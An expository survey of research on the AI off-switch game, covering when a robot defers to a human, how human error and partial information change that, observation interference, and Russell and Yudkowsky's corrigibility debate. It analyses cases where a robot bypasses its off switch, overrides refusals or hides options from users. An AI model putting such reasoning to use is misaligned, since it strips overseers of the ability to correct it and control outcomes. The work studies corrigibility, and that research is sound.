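The robot already has a distribution over U when the game starts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the earlier stage in which the robot acquires that distribution. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Here the message is a set of choices the human has made between pairs of options.

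The running example is a robot learning how much butter a human likes in her risotto. The robot sees only comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. It starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are the possible ways her enjoyment could depend on the butter. Each comparison rules out the curves that conflict with it. The robot then thinks of a new recipe and can make it at once, ask her first or do nothing. U is how much better or worse the new recipe would be than the best one she already knows, which takes the place of the zero point.

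Benavoli and colleagues re-prove the earlier results in this setting. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot again has no reason to disable its off switch. They also find that the human has no incentive to lie in her comparisons. This makes sense because she and the robot share a payoff, so misleading it would only make it serve her worse.

However many comparisons the robot sees, it learns only which of two recipes she prefers, not by how much, so very different curves can fit them all. Theorem 1 still holds, because it needs only the sign of U. The *size* of Δ is less reliable, because it depends partly on the scale that the designer built into the robot's prior. That becomes a problem once a robot has to weigh Δ against something else, such as the inconvenience of interrupting her.

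### Uncertainty and usefulness

Because Δ increases with σ, a designer might be tempted to make a robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined what would be lost by doing this, using the case of a designer who programs a robot for customers the designer will never meet. The designer knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of their own U. Both the variation and the noise follow normal distributions. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to overestimate the noise.

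Customers got the highest average utility from the robot when σ matched that of the correct posterior, which is based on the real level of noise. The incentive to defer kept rising with σ past that point, so a designer who kept adding uncertainty would get a robot that was more inclined to defer but less useful.

The loss occurs even when the human makes no mistakes and can block every bad action, because she can only respond to the action the robot proposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a robot with no idea what she wants can't pick the right action to propose.

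Suppose that 70 per cent of guests like a central hotel and the rest like a quiet one. A guest gets a utility of 10 from the kind they like and −10 from the other, and refuses any hotel they would dislike. The robot also has a hint about each guest's preference, perhaps from an earlier trip, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the robot weighs the hint correctly, it proposes the hotel the hint suggests, and 80 per cent of guests accept, for an average utility of 8.

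Now suppose the designer makes the robot believe that the hint is right only 60 per cent of the time. Even when the hint points to the quiet hotel, the robot thinks the guest is more likely to like the central one, so it proposes the central hotel to everyone. Only 70 per cent accept, and the average falls to 7. Whichever way the hint points, the robot now thinks the guest is more likely to dislike its proposal than before, so it has more incentive to defer.

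Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied the number of actions the robot could choose from. When it had more options, securing a given minimum Δ meant giving up more utility. The hotel example suggests why. If there were ten hotels and the most popular suited only 30 per cent of guests, a robot that proposed it to everyone would average 3, while a robot that followed a hint that was right 80 per cent of the time would still average 8. The researchers infer that it will probably be harder to give machines an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex. Their evidence is a simulation of a very small game, so it supports the direction of the effect better than any estimate of its size.

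They also conclude that building systems that allow themselves to be turned off is likely to make those systems less valuable. This seems too strong when the human makes no mistakes. A robot with the correct posterior then already has a positive incentive to defer whenever it is unsure of the sign of U, and it is also as useful as it can be. Giving an *overconfident* robot more uncertainty, up to the correct amount, improves both its incentive to defer and its usefulness. The two conflict only if the designer wants a larger Δ than the evidence supports, and the designer would have little reason to want that unless something else, such as mistakes by the human, were pushing the robot towards acting on its own.

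## When the human errs or lacks information

People sometimes refuse things they would have liked and agree to things they later regret. A robot that defers to such a person misses some good outcomes and causes some bad ones, so it may expect to do better by acting without asking.

### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

Suppose Ann gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't work out this case, but the result follows in a few lines from their definition of Δ.

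As before, let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the good that the robot expects from the action and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the harm. Ann lets through a share 1 − ε of the good and a share ε of the harm, so deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. If μ, the robot's average estimate of U, is positive, its best alternative is to act at once, which is worth G − L. The difference is

Δ = (1 − ε)L − εG = (1 − ε) × E[max(−U, 0)] − ε × E[max(U, 0)].

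The first term is the harm Ann prevents, and the second is the good she blocks by mistake. The robot has an incentive to defer only while

ε < L / (G + L) = E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|,

where E|U| is the average size of U, ignoring its sign.

For the hotel whose value to the owner lies between −40 and 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so the limit is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For the hotel that the robot is 90 per cent sure about, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is about 1.2 per cent.

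If μ is negative, G and L swap places in the formula, because the robot's best alternative is then to switch itself off. If Ann made too many mistakes, such a robot would drop its proposal without asking her. Her mistakes give a robot a reason to act without asking her only when it already leans towards acting.

### Listening without obeying

Neth derives the 1.2 per cent limit in his own analysis of the hotel example. He points out that a wrong answer need not be Ann's mistake, since a noisy channel might turn her "yes" into a "no". She might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants or mislead the robot for strategic reasons, and a better microphone would fix none of these. Making wrong answers rarer doesn't guarantee deference, because a more confident robot has a lower limit. If the robot thinks U lies between −1 and 99, the limit is about 0.01 per cent.

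Neth notes that this doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring a refusal. If ε is 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7, compared with 40 for booking at once. A robot that could hear Ann's answer and then decide for itself would also expect 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring is worth less only because the robot has to obey a refusal.

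By Bayes' rule, about 84 per cent of the refusals the robot hears are genuine. It would still book, because a 16 per cent chance of a hotel worth 45 on average outweighs an 84 per cent chance of one worth −5. If the robot's beliefs are right, overriding Ann benefits her on average, but in most of the cases where it overrides her, she ends up in a hotel she didn't want.

An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that a robot in this position shouldn't always defer. Neth accepts that the robot's reasoning looks fine if its prior is reasonable. However, the off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify a person's objective correctly, and he thinks specifying a correct prior over objectives is presumably just as hard. He borrows Russell's example of a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot were confident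 enough in the plan, it would go ahead without asking.

The error-rate formula suggests that confidence alone is not enough to cause this. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is worth 10, but sees a 1 per cent chance that people hate the orange sky so much that the plan is worth −500. Then G is 9.9 and L is 5, so the robot would defer unless people's answers were wrong more than about 34 per cent of the time. To go ahead despite a low error rate, it would also have to think that the plan couldn't do much harm.

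Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer might be very rare. He answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if its effects are irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. His argument refutes the claim that deference is guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often a well-designed robot would disobey.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

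The formula changes if Ann makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let ε₊ be the probability that she stops a good action and ε₋ the probability that she allows a harmful one. If μ is positive, the same steps as before give

Δ = (1 − ε₋)L − ε₊G.

For the hotel that the robot is 90 per cent sure about, G is 81 times as large as L, so wrong refusals matter far more than wrong approvals. Suppose one supervisor never refuses a good hotel but lets half of the bad ones through. The robot's incentive to defer to her, Δ, is 0.25. Another supervisor catches every bad hotel but also refuses 2 per cent of the good ones. For her, Δ is about −0.31, so the robot would bypass her, even though someone choosing a supervisor for safety might well have preferred her.

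Wängberg and colleagues use a different method to handle unequal mistakes. Game theory normally assumes rational players, so they replace the error-prone human with a rational one whose utility function is random. With some probability she maximises her real utility function u, and otherwise she maximises −u. She has only two moves, so choosing the worse one according to u is the same as choosing the better one according to −u. Depending on her utility function and the sign of U, the robot is in one of four games. Her interests and the robot's coincide in two of them and are exactly opposed in the other two. The robot can't tell which game it is in, so it averages over all four.

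They conclude that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. Their printed rule for comparing acting with deferring contains a mistake, and taken literally, the robot would never act under it. The expected values in their proof give the formula above.

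Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. This objection affects the interpretation more than the result, because anyone who errs between two options chooses the worse one, and the utility-minimising human is just a way to represent that mistake. Benavoli and colleagues also object, fairly, that the robot in this model never learns the person's preferences, although such learning is central to Russell's principles.

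The claim that five numbers are enough for *any* pattern of human error has a bigger problem. They are enough only if, once the sign of U is known, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the size of U. Suppose a good hotel is equally likely to be worth 2 or 98 to Ann, and she wrongly refuses half of the hotels worth 2 and none of those worth 98. She decides correctly on 75 per cent of good hotels, and their average value is 50, so the five-number formula gives her decisions about them a value of 37.5. The true figure is 49.5, because she makes mistakes only about the hotels that are worth little to her.

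### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person of this kind, whom they call *noisily rational*. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 2, she is wrong about 27 per cent of the time when U is 2 or −2, but less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 10 or −10. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows without limit her decision approaches a fair coin toss.

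If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely Ann is to allow the action when its utility is slightly higher. A *correction* is a decision by Ann that differs from what the robot would have done alone. She corrects the robot by stopping the action if μ is positive and by allowing it if μ is negative.

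The proof uses a property of normal distributions:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)].

The left-hand side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of deferring leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]). The term 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that Ann stops the action, which is the probability of a correction.

The first term of the theorem is the gain from Ann's decisions depending on U. It is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when Ann responds more strongly to differences in utility. If on average she doesn't become more likely to allow the action as its utility rises, the first term can't be positive and the robot has no incentive to defer. The second term is the utility the robot would expect to lose if corrections happened at random. If μ is exactly 0, this term disappears, and the robot has some incentive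 to defer to any noisily rational human, however error-prone.

The table works out the two terms for a robot with μ = 10 and σ = 10.

| Human | Gain from her response to U | Expected loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| β = 2 | 2.41 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
| β = 10 | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |

The person with β = 2 gives the wrong answer about 6.7 per cent of the time overall. If she made mistakes just as often but regardless of the stakes, Δ would be only 0.05. So a robot that knows how often someone is wrong, but not when, may badly misjudge whether to defer to them.

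Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible designer wouldn't put a prominent off switch within the toddler's reach. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler's presses have almost nothing to do with how well it is driving, so π′ is close to 0. Obeying the switch would therefore bring almost nothing but the expected loss from stopping for no reason. If the car's model is right, ignoring the toddler is in the toddler's interest. They add that this argument depends on the toddler's limited ability to reason and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

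### Learning from someone who makes mistakes

In the models above, the robot starts with a belief about U, and the human's mistakes matter only when she answers. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, her mistakes also matter earlier, when the robot learns her taste in risotto from her comparisons of recipes. Random noise shifts how good each recipe seems to her. She nearly always picks a recipe that is much better than the alternative, but her choice between two almost equally good ones is close to random. The same kind of noise affects her later decision about whether to switch the robot off.

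They prove that if the human can make mistakes and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never the robot's best choice. If the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on how noisy her decisions are and how uncertain the robot is. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but not sufficient. If communicating lowers the human's utility, a robot that is certain of that utility bypasses her even when she makes no mistakes.

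Benavoli and colleagues obtain similar results for a person who cannot tell apart two recipes with close utilities, and for a person with several conflicting utilities. Deferring may then have a set of possible payoffs instead of a single expected value, so the robot sometimes cannot find a best option.

They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a taste curve at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and calculated what a robot would do under four methods of estimating the curve. One method kept only the most probable curve, which they treat as equivalent to using a neural network with no measure of uncertainty. A robot using this method never deferred. The other three methods tracked the uncertainty, with varying accuracy, and led to similar decisions.

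The theorem already implies that the first robot would never defer. The similarity between the other methods is more informative, because accurate Bayesian updating takes a lot of computation and a designer may have to use an approximation. The simulations also include disobedience that can't be justified as serving the human. The robot with a single curve has the right model of how the human chooses, but it ignores the uncertainty that remains after 30 noisy comparisons.

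### A rational human who knows less than the robot

A person can also make the wrong decision because she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The human is perfectly rational, and the two still share a payoff.

In their main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant gets some code from another AI agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant can tell which. It can run the code, ask the user for permission or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has these payoffs:

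| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, without saying what kind of code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The user and assistant's expected payoff is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user should still refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues find that no other plan does as well.

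If the assistant always asks, the user gets every decision about legacy code wrong. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. These are the best choices she can make with what she knows, but the assistant can see the code, so it can tell when she will be wrong.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, as in the original off-switch game. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even when neither party knows the full situation.

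Garber and colleagues show that the best plan can have the assistant defer less when the user knows more. In their example, a user may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely. Code of type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running type A without asking and asking only about type B is worth 4/3. Her extra information lets the code run in every case except the one worth −5, provided the assistant stops asking about type A.

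More communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that allowing an assistant just one more possible message can change its best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three equally likely system versions, known only to the user, and three equally likely kinds of code, known only to the assistant:

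| User's system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Version 2 | +5 | −2 | +5 |
| Version 3 | +5 | +5 | −2 |

If the assistant can't describe the code, its best plan is to always ask. The user refuses on version 1 and agrees on the others, which gives an expected payoff of 16/9.

If the assistant can attach one of two labels to its request, always asking means giving two of the three kinds of code the same label, and the best it can achieve is 18/9. It does better by using the labels for Y and Z and running X without asking. This gives 19/9, because the only loss is 1, when the user has version 1. With a third label, the assistant could go back to asking every time, for a payoff of 20/9. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant able to tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

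In the file-deletion example, the assistant could tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern. Asking every time would then be worth 2, which is better than running legacy code without permission. This becomes harder as the gap in knowledge grows, and Garber and colleagues worry most about AI systems that have vast amounts of information that people lack.

When the assistant avoids the off switch in these games, it serves the user as measured by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may omit things she cares about, so maximising it could harm her. They also leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

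### Controlling what the human sees

Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from being asked by the assistant. Giving her more information can sometimes lower the expected payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this kind of behaviour in detail in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They say an assistant *interferes with observations* if it gives the human a less informative view of the situation when another action would have had the same effects and given a more informative view.

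In their first example, a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and asks for a list of the available versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only hide entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work.

Hiding an entry removes information, but a user who knows the policy learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't reduce what the human can learn. The assistant has no need to hide entries if it can freely tell the user what it knows, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues note that in practice communication takes time and people may misunderstand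 it.

An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn what she wants. In one example, a user has a strong preference between computers built around graphics processors and computers built around ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two brands of ordinary processor. Only ordinary computers are available. If she sees this, the assistant can learn only her brand preference from her choice. If it makes one of them look like a graphics computer, it can learn her strong preference instead and use it when it later picks a computer for her. She may get the brand she likes less this time, but the later benefit outweighs that loss.

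Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant wouldn't need this trick if it could communicate freely with the user, or if she used her choice as a code for her strong preference. They think people are unlikely to use such codes. They acknowledge that an assistant could ask about a single decision, but they have in mind cases with so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

The remaining reason for interference is human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which reveals how much each setting is worth, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. After reading the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses correctly about 98 per cent of the time, and her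 expected utility is about 3.93. With the manual, it is about 3.86, because when she learns that only 1 is at stake, she chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time.

Emmons and colleagues motivate this example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include any difficulty in reading. The manual does worse only because they assume that people become careless when they know little is at stake. They didn't test this on people, and the difference is small, so the example is weak evidence that real assistants should withhold details.

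They also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one that the user could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from her. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew about the second attribute, the more products it did best to hide. If the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five.

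In all of these cases, interference serves the human if the assistant's model is right, because Emmons and colleagues look only for policies that maximise her payoff. But an assistant that hides four out of five products has effectively made the choice, even though the user makes the final selection. An assistant could likewise leave its off switch working and still decide the outcome by controlling what the person at the switch can see.

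## The fixed-objective agent as the limit of certainty

A robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure whether its plan would be good for Ann. Russell calls the standard model, in which the machine has no such doubt, "an extreme special case" of the uncertain-objective model. He says the standard model applies only when it is reasonable to suppose that people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly, at least within the machine's scope of action.

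His mathematical claim is that a machine uncertain about its objective becomes a fixed-objective machine as its uncertainty shrinks to zero. He also gives advice about when anyone should build a fixed-objective machine. The off-switch game is simple enough that the mathematical claim can be checked at every level of uncertainty.

### Shrinking the uncertainty

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 1, and let the standard deviation σ fall. For a human who makes no mistakes, the incentive to defer is Δ = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ), which equals L, the expected harm she would prevent. The expected good, G, is 1 + L, so the highest error rate at which the robot still defers is L / (1 + 2L). The last column of the table gives Δ for a human who gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes.

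| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ, no mistakes | Highest error rate tolerated | Δ, 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% | 0.378 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% | −0.0058 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 1.8 in a million | −0.0100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0100 |

If Ann makes no mistakes, Δ falls to zero as σ does, but never below it. Deferring is strictly the best option at every positive σ. At the limit, σ = 0, the robot is indifferent between deferring and acting, but it has no incentive to disable its off switch. This indifference is fragile, and Δ becomes tiny long before σ does. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 divides Δ by about 20, and halving it again divides Δ by about 2,400.

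If Ann errs 1 per cent of the time, the robot switches from deferring to acting when σ drops below about 0.58. At that point it still assigns a 4 per cent chance to its action harming her. If she errs once in a thousand times, it switches at about 0.41, and if she errs once in a million, at about 0.24. Nobody is reliable enough to keep this robot deferring until it is certain, so it starts to behave like a standard-model machine while it is still uncertain.

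How early this happens depends on the bell curve, which assigns almost no probability to disasters. Suppose the robot instead sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the action is worth −24, and otherwise expects it to be worth slightly more than 1. The mean is still 1 and the standard deviation is still 0.25, but the robot now tolerates an error rate of 0.24 per cent, more than a thousand times the figure in the table.

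Changing the shape of the belief can only delay the switch, though. For any positive μ, the harm max(−U, 0) is at most (U − μ)² / 4μ, because (U + μ)² can't be negative. Averaging both sides gives L ≤ σ² / 4μ. The error rate that the robot tolerates is always below L / μ, so it goes to zero with σ whatever the shape of the belief. The exception is a robot whose average estimate is exactly 0. It expects to gain nothing by acting without asking, so at any positive σ it defers to anyone who is right more than half the time.

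### What happens at certainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the end point as Corollary 1 of their off-switch paper: if the robot puts all its probability on a single reward function, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. The proof takes only a few lines. Let u be the value of U that the robot is sure of. There is nothing left to average over, so the definition of Δ becomes

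Δ = π(u)u − max{u, 0}.

If u is positive, this equals −u(1 − π(u)), which is negative unless Ann is certain to allow the action, when it is zero. If u is negative, it equals uπ(u), which is negative unless she is certain to stop the action, when it is zero. A robot that is sure of U therefore never expects to gain by deferring, and it expects to lose unless Ann is certain to make the choice it would have made alone.

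The equation printed in the paper has these two cases reversed. For u = 5 and a human who allows the action 90 per cent of the time, it would give the robot an incentive to defer of 4.5, when the definition gives −0.5. As printed, Δ could never be negative, and the corollary wouldn't follow. The paper's proof of Theorem 2 contains the same slip, although the theorem is correct. The corollary's condition on the human is also slightly stronger than necessary. She needs to decide correctly only at u, since the robot assigns no probability to any other value. If u is exactly 0, all three options have the same value.

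Once the robot is sure of U, the probability that Ann allows the action is a single number, so to the robot she is no different from the coin at the switch, however good her judgement.

Russell described the limit slightly differently in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that assistance games make machines correctable. The exchange appears in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell wrote that the robot announces its plan and waits, unless it can already be sure of the human's decision, in which case it is indifferent between waiting and not waiting. This agrees with the corollary if the human makes no mistakes, since a robot that is sure of the sign of U is then also sure of her decision. But if she does make mistakes, a robot that is sure of U is still unsure what she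 will do, and yet it prefers not to wait for her decision.

### Three ways to get a standard-model machine

Certainty is one cause of this behaviour among several. Take the robot that wanted to rearrange Ann's kitchen and thought the result equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, for an average of 2. Here are three variants of it, all of which rearrange the kitchen without asking:

- **The certain robot** believes that the new kitchen is worth exactly 2.
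- **The cut-off robot** has the original belief, but Ann is away and it has no way to learn more. By the averaging result, it acts as if the value were 2.
- **The deaf robot** has the original belief and Ann is standing at the switch, but it thinks she presses at random 5 per cent of the time. It values deferring at 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so it acts.

Someone watching the cut-off robot and the deaf robot work could not tell them apart, but different repairs would make them defer. The cut-off robot needs only a telephone. If Ann can answer truthfully, deferring is worth 5 to it, so it will call her. A telephone does not help the deaf robot if it thinks that what she says by telephone is random too. It needs a better model of Ann, and with one it would also value deferring at 5.

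Neither repair works on a robot that is certain of its objective. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. If the robot assigns zero probability to Ann hating the new kitchen, nothing she says or does can raise it, and someone would have to change the robot's belief directly.

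The coffee robot in the opening example was certain of its objective and also unable to learn more about it, so certainty alone may not explain its behaviour. In practice, being unable to learn may be the more common problem. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's point that a machine stops exploring and starts acting on its best guess when it no longer expects evidence that could resolve its remaining uncertainty. This could happen while the machine is still very uncertain.

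A machine can also start out uncertain about its objective and become a standard-model machine during a single run. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes an assistance game in which the human says nothing useful until some moment, then communicates her whole reward function. If the game has a solution, it has one in which the machine follows the best policy for that reward function from then on. There is nothing wrong with its becoming a standard-model machine in this game, because the reward function it received is the true one. The human's actions in the game also never change the world directly, so she has no off switch for the machine to disable.

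### When the objective is known, the game disappears

An assistance game has two players because the human knows the goal and the robot doesn't. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if the robot also knows the goal, a single planner could choose for both players, because they share a payoff and neither has private information. The game then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action pairs a human action with a robot action.

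In their example, a human and a robot build with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more, then the robot does the same. The human wants either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct placement earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

| Human's block | Robot's block | If she wants the squat shape | If she wants the tall shape |
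|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

If both players know which shape she wants, they look for the highest number in that shape's column. The tall shape has two equally good plans, so they still have to make sure they don't both put a block on top, but the robot sees her move before it acts and can fill in whatever is missing.

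If only she knows which shape she wants, the robot has to plan with its beliefs. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.25 for the squat shape and assumes that she works as if she were alone. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the squat shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for the squat shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4. This is still less than half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been sure she wanted the tall shape and completed it from the side.

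So if she wants the squat shape, nothing she does will make the robot build it. Lazarski and Fisac show that this happens whenever the robot's initial probability that she wants the squat shape is below one third, however rational it takes her to be. They call such a robot incorrigible in the short term. In this task, a robot that gives 3 to 1 odds on the tall shape builds the same shape as a robot that is certain she wants the tall one.

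The remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do slightly better to put her block on top, because even a naive robot would then be sure of her goal. A block at the side is therefore a sign that she wants the squat shape. If the human is perfectly rational, this robot becomes sure of the squat shape after one move, even if it initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.01. It would learn nothing if it had started at 0, so the difference between near-certainty and certainty matters a lot here, though it did not seem to in the off-switch game. But the result requires a human who reasons carefully about how the robot reasons, and the less likely the robot initially thought her goal was, the closer to perfectly rational she has to be.

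### Being certain and being right

Russell's condition for using the standard model was that people can specify the objective completely and correctly. Corollary 1 has no condition about correctness. Suppose that the robot is sure U is 1 and knows that Ann gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. It expects to gain 0.01 by acting without asking, and it makes this choice whatever the true value of U. If U really is 1, Ann is better off by 0.01 on average. If U is really −20, acting leaves her 20 worse off, while asking would have left her 0.2 worse off on average.

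The limit therefore includes a large class of machines that Russell's advice rules out, those that are certain and wrong. In the exchange in Astral Codex Ten, he says that absolutely certain and absolutely incorrect knowledge should never occur in his model, because the machine starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. This describes how a designer should choose the prior, but the robot's calculations don't guarantee that it will avoid being certain and wrong.

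Certainty about the objective also differs from certainty about U, because the robot may still be unsure of the facts. Suppose a robot knows that a quiet hotel is worth 10 to Ann and a noisy one −15. It has found a hotel that is quiet unless there is building work next door, and it thinks the probability of building work is 0.2. Booking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. If Ann knows whether there is building work, deferring to her is worth 8, so Δ is 3. Similarly, the assistant in the last section's file-deletion game knew every payoff in the table and still had reason to ask about modern code.

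A machine with a fixed and fully known objective can have a good reason to defer. Corollary 1 does not cover this case because it infers a single value of U from a single reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this in their comment on the corollary, which describes a robot that knows U precisely and has the same capabilities as the human.

This kind of deference lasts only as long as the robot thinks Ann is pursuing the same objective. A robot that counts only delivered coffee will stop for Ann if it believes she presses the switch when she has noticed something wrong with the coffee machine. If it then learns that she presses the switch to protect a vase in its path, it can no longer learn anything about coffee from her presses, and it goes back to treating them as interference. A machine with a fixed objective is therefore open to correction about the facts but not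 about what the designer forgot.

### Which model contains the other?

An obvious objection to Russell's claim is that "maximise whatever Ann wants" is itself a fixed objective. On this view, the uncertain-objective machine is a standard-model machine with an unusual goal, and Russell has the relationship backwards.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives a philosophical argument for this, with roots in Aristotle and Hume. Learning means adjusting something in response to a measure of error, and measuring error requires a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because queens help to win games, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. If a machine adjusted what it took to be its final goal, it would need a further standard to guide the adjustment. That standard would be its real final goal, so a final goal can't be learned.

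Petersen applies this to a design that the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours in *Superintelligence* (2014). The machine considers many utility functions and gives each a probability of being the correct one. A utility function is correct if it meets a background criterion, such as fitting the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine's guesses about those values can change completely while its goal of acting on them stays the same. Bostrom agrees that such a machine "retains an unchanging final goal" and that learning changes only its beliefs about that goal.

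The mathematical version is short. Write θ for Ann's tastes and R_θ for the reward function that goes with them. Instead of saying that the robot doesn't know its reward function, put θ into the state of the world, as a part that never changes and that the robot can't see. Then define

R*(s, θ, a) = R_θ(s, a).

The robot knows R* exactly but lacks a fact about the world, just as it might not know whether the kitchen shelf will bear the weight of the plates. Planning researchers have studied problems of this kind, called *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), for decades. Lazarski and Fisac explain that solving an assistance game reduces to solving a POMDP in which the robot's probabilities over goals summarise everything it has learned about them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a similar reduction, fixing a model of the human so that ordinary planning and learning methods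 can be applied to the game. It also notes that some of the earliest work on assistance called these problems "hidden-goal MDPs".

So both containment claims are true. The new model reduces to the old one when its prior puts all its weight on one θ, and adding a hidden θ to the old model produces the new one. Calling one model a "special case" of the other therefore doesn't show that either is more fundamental, and on its own it implies nothing about safety.

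Calling the new model a case of the old is right about one important thing, the limit on what can be corrected. Ann can change the robot's beliefs about what she wants, but she can't by the same means change the rule it uses to infer her wants from her behaviour. If the designer wrote that rule badly, the robot has the same reason to protect it as any fixed-objective machine has to protect its objective. Yudkowsky makes this point in his exchange with Russell, saying that such a system "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function". Astral Codex Ten adds that someone still has to write the rule and get it right the first time. Russell replies that by this standard, writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct would be no advance on guessing them. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule which learned all human preferences correctly would almost certainly be much simpler than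 the preferences themselves. But he doesn't think anyone knows such a rule, and he argues that learning preferences this way does nothing to make the machine easier to shut down.

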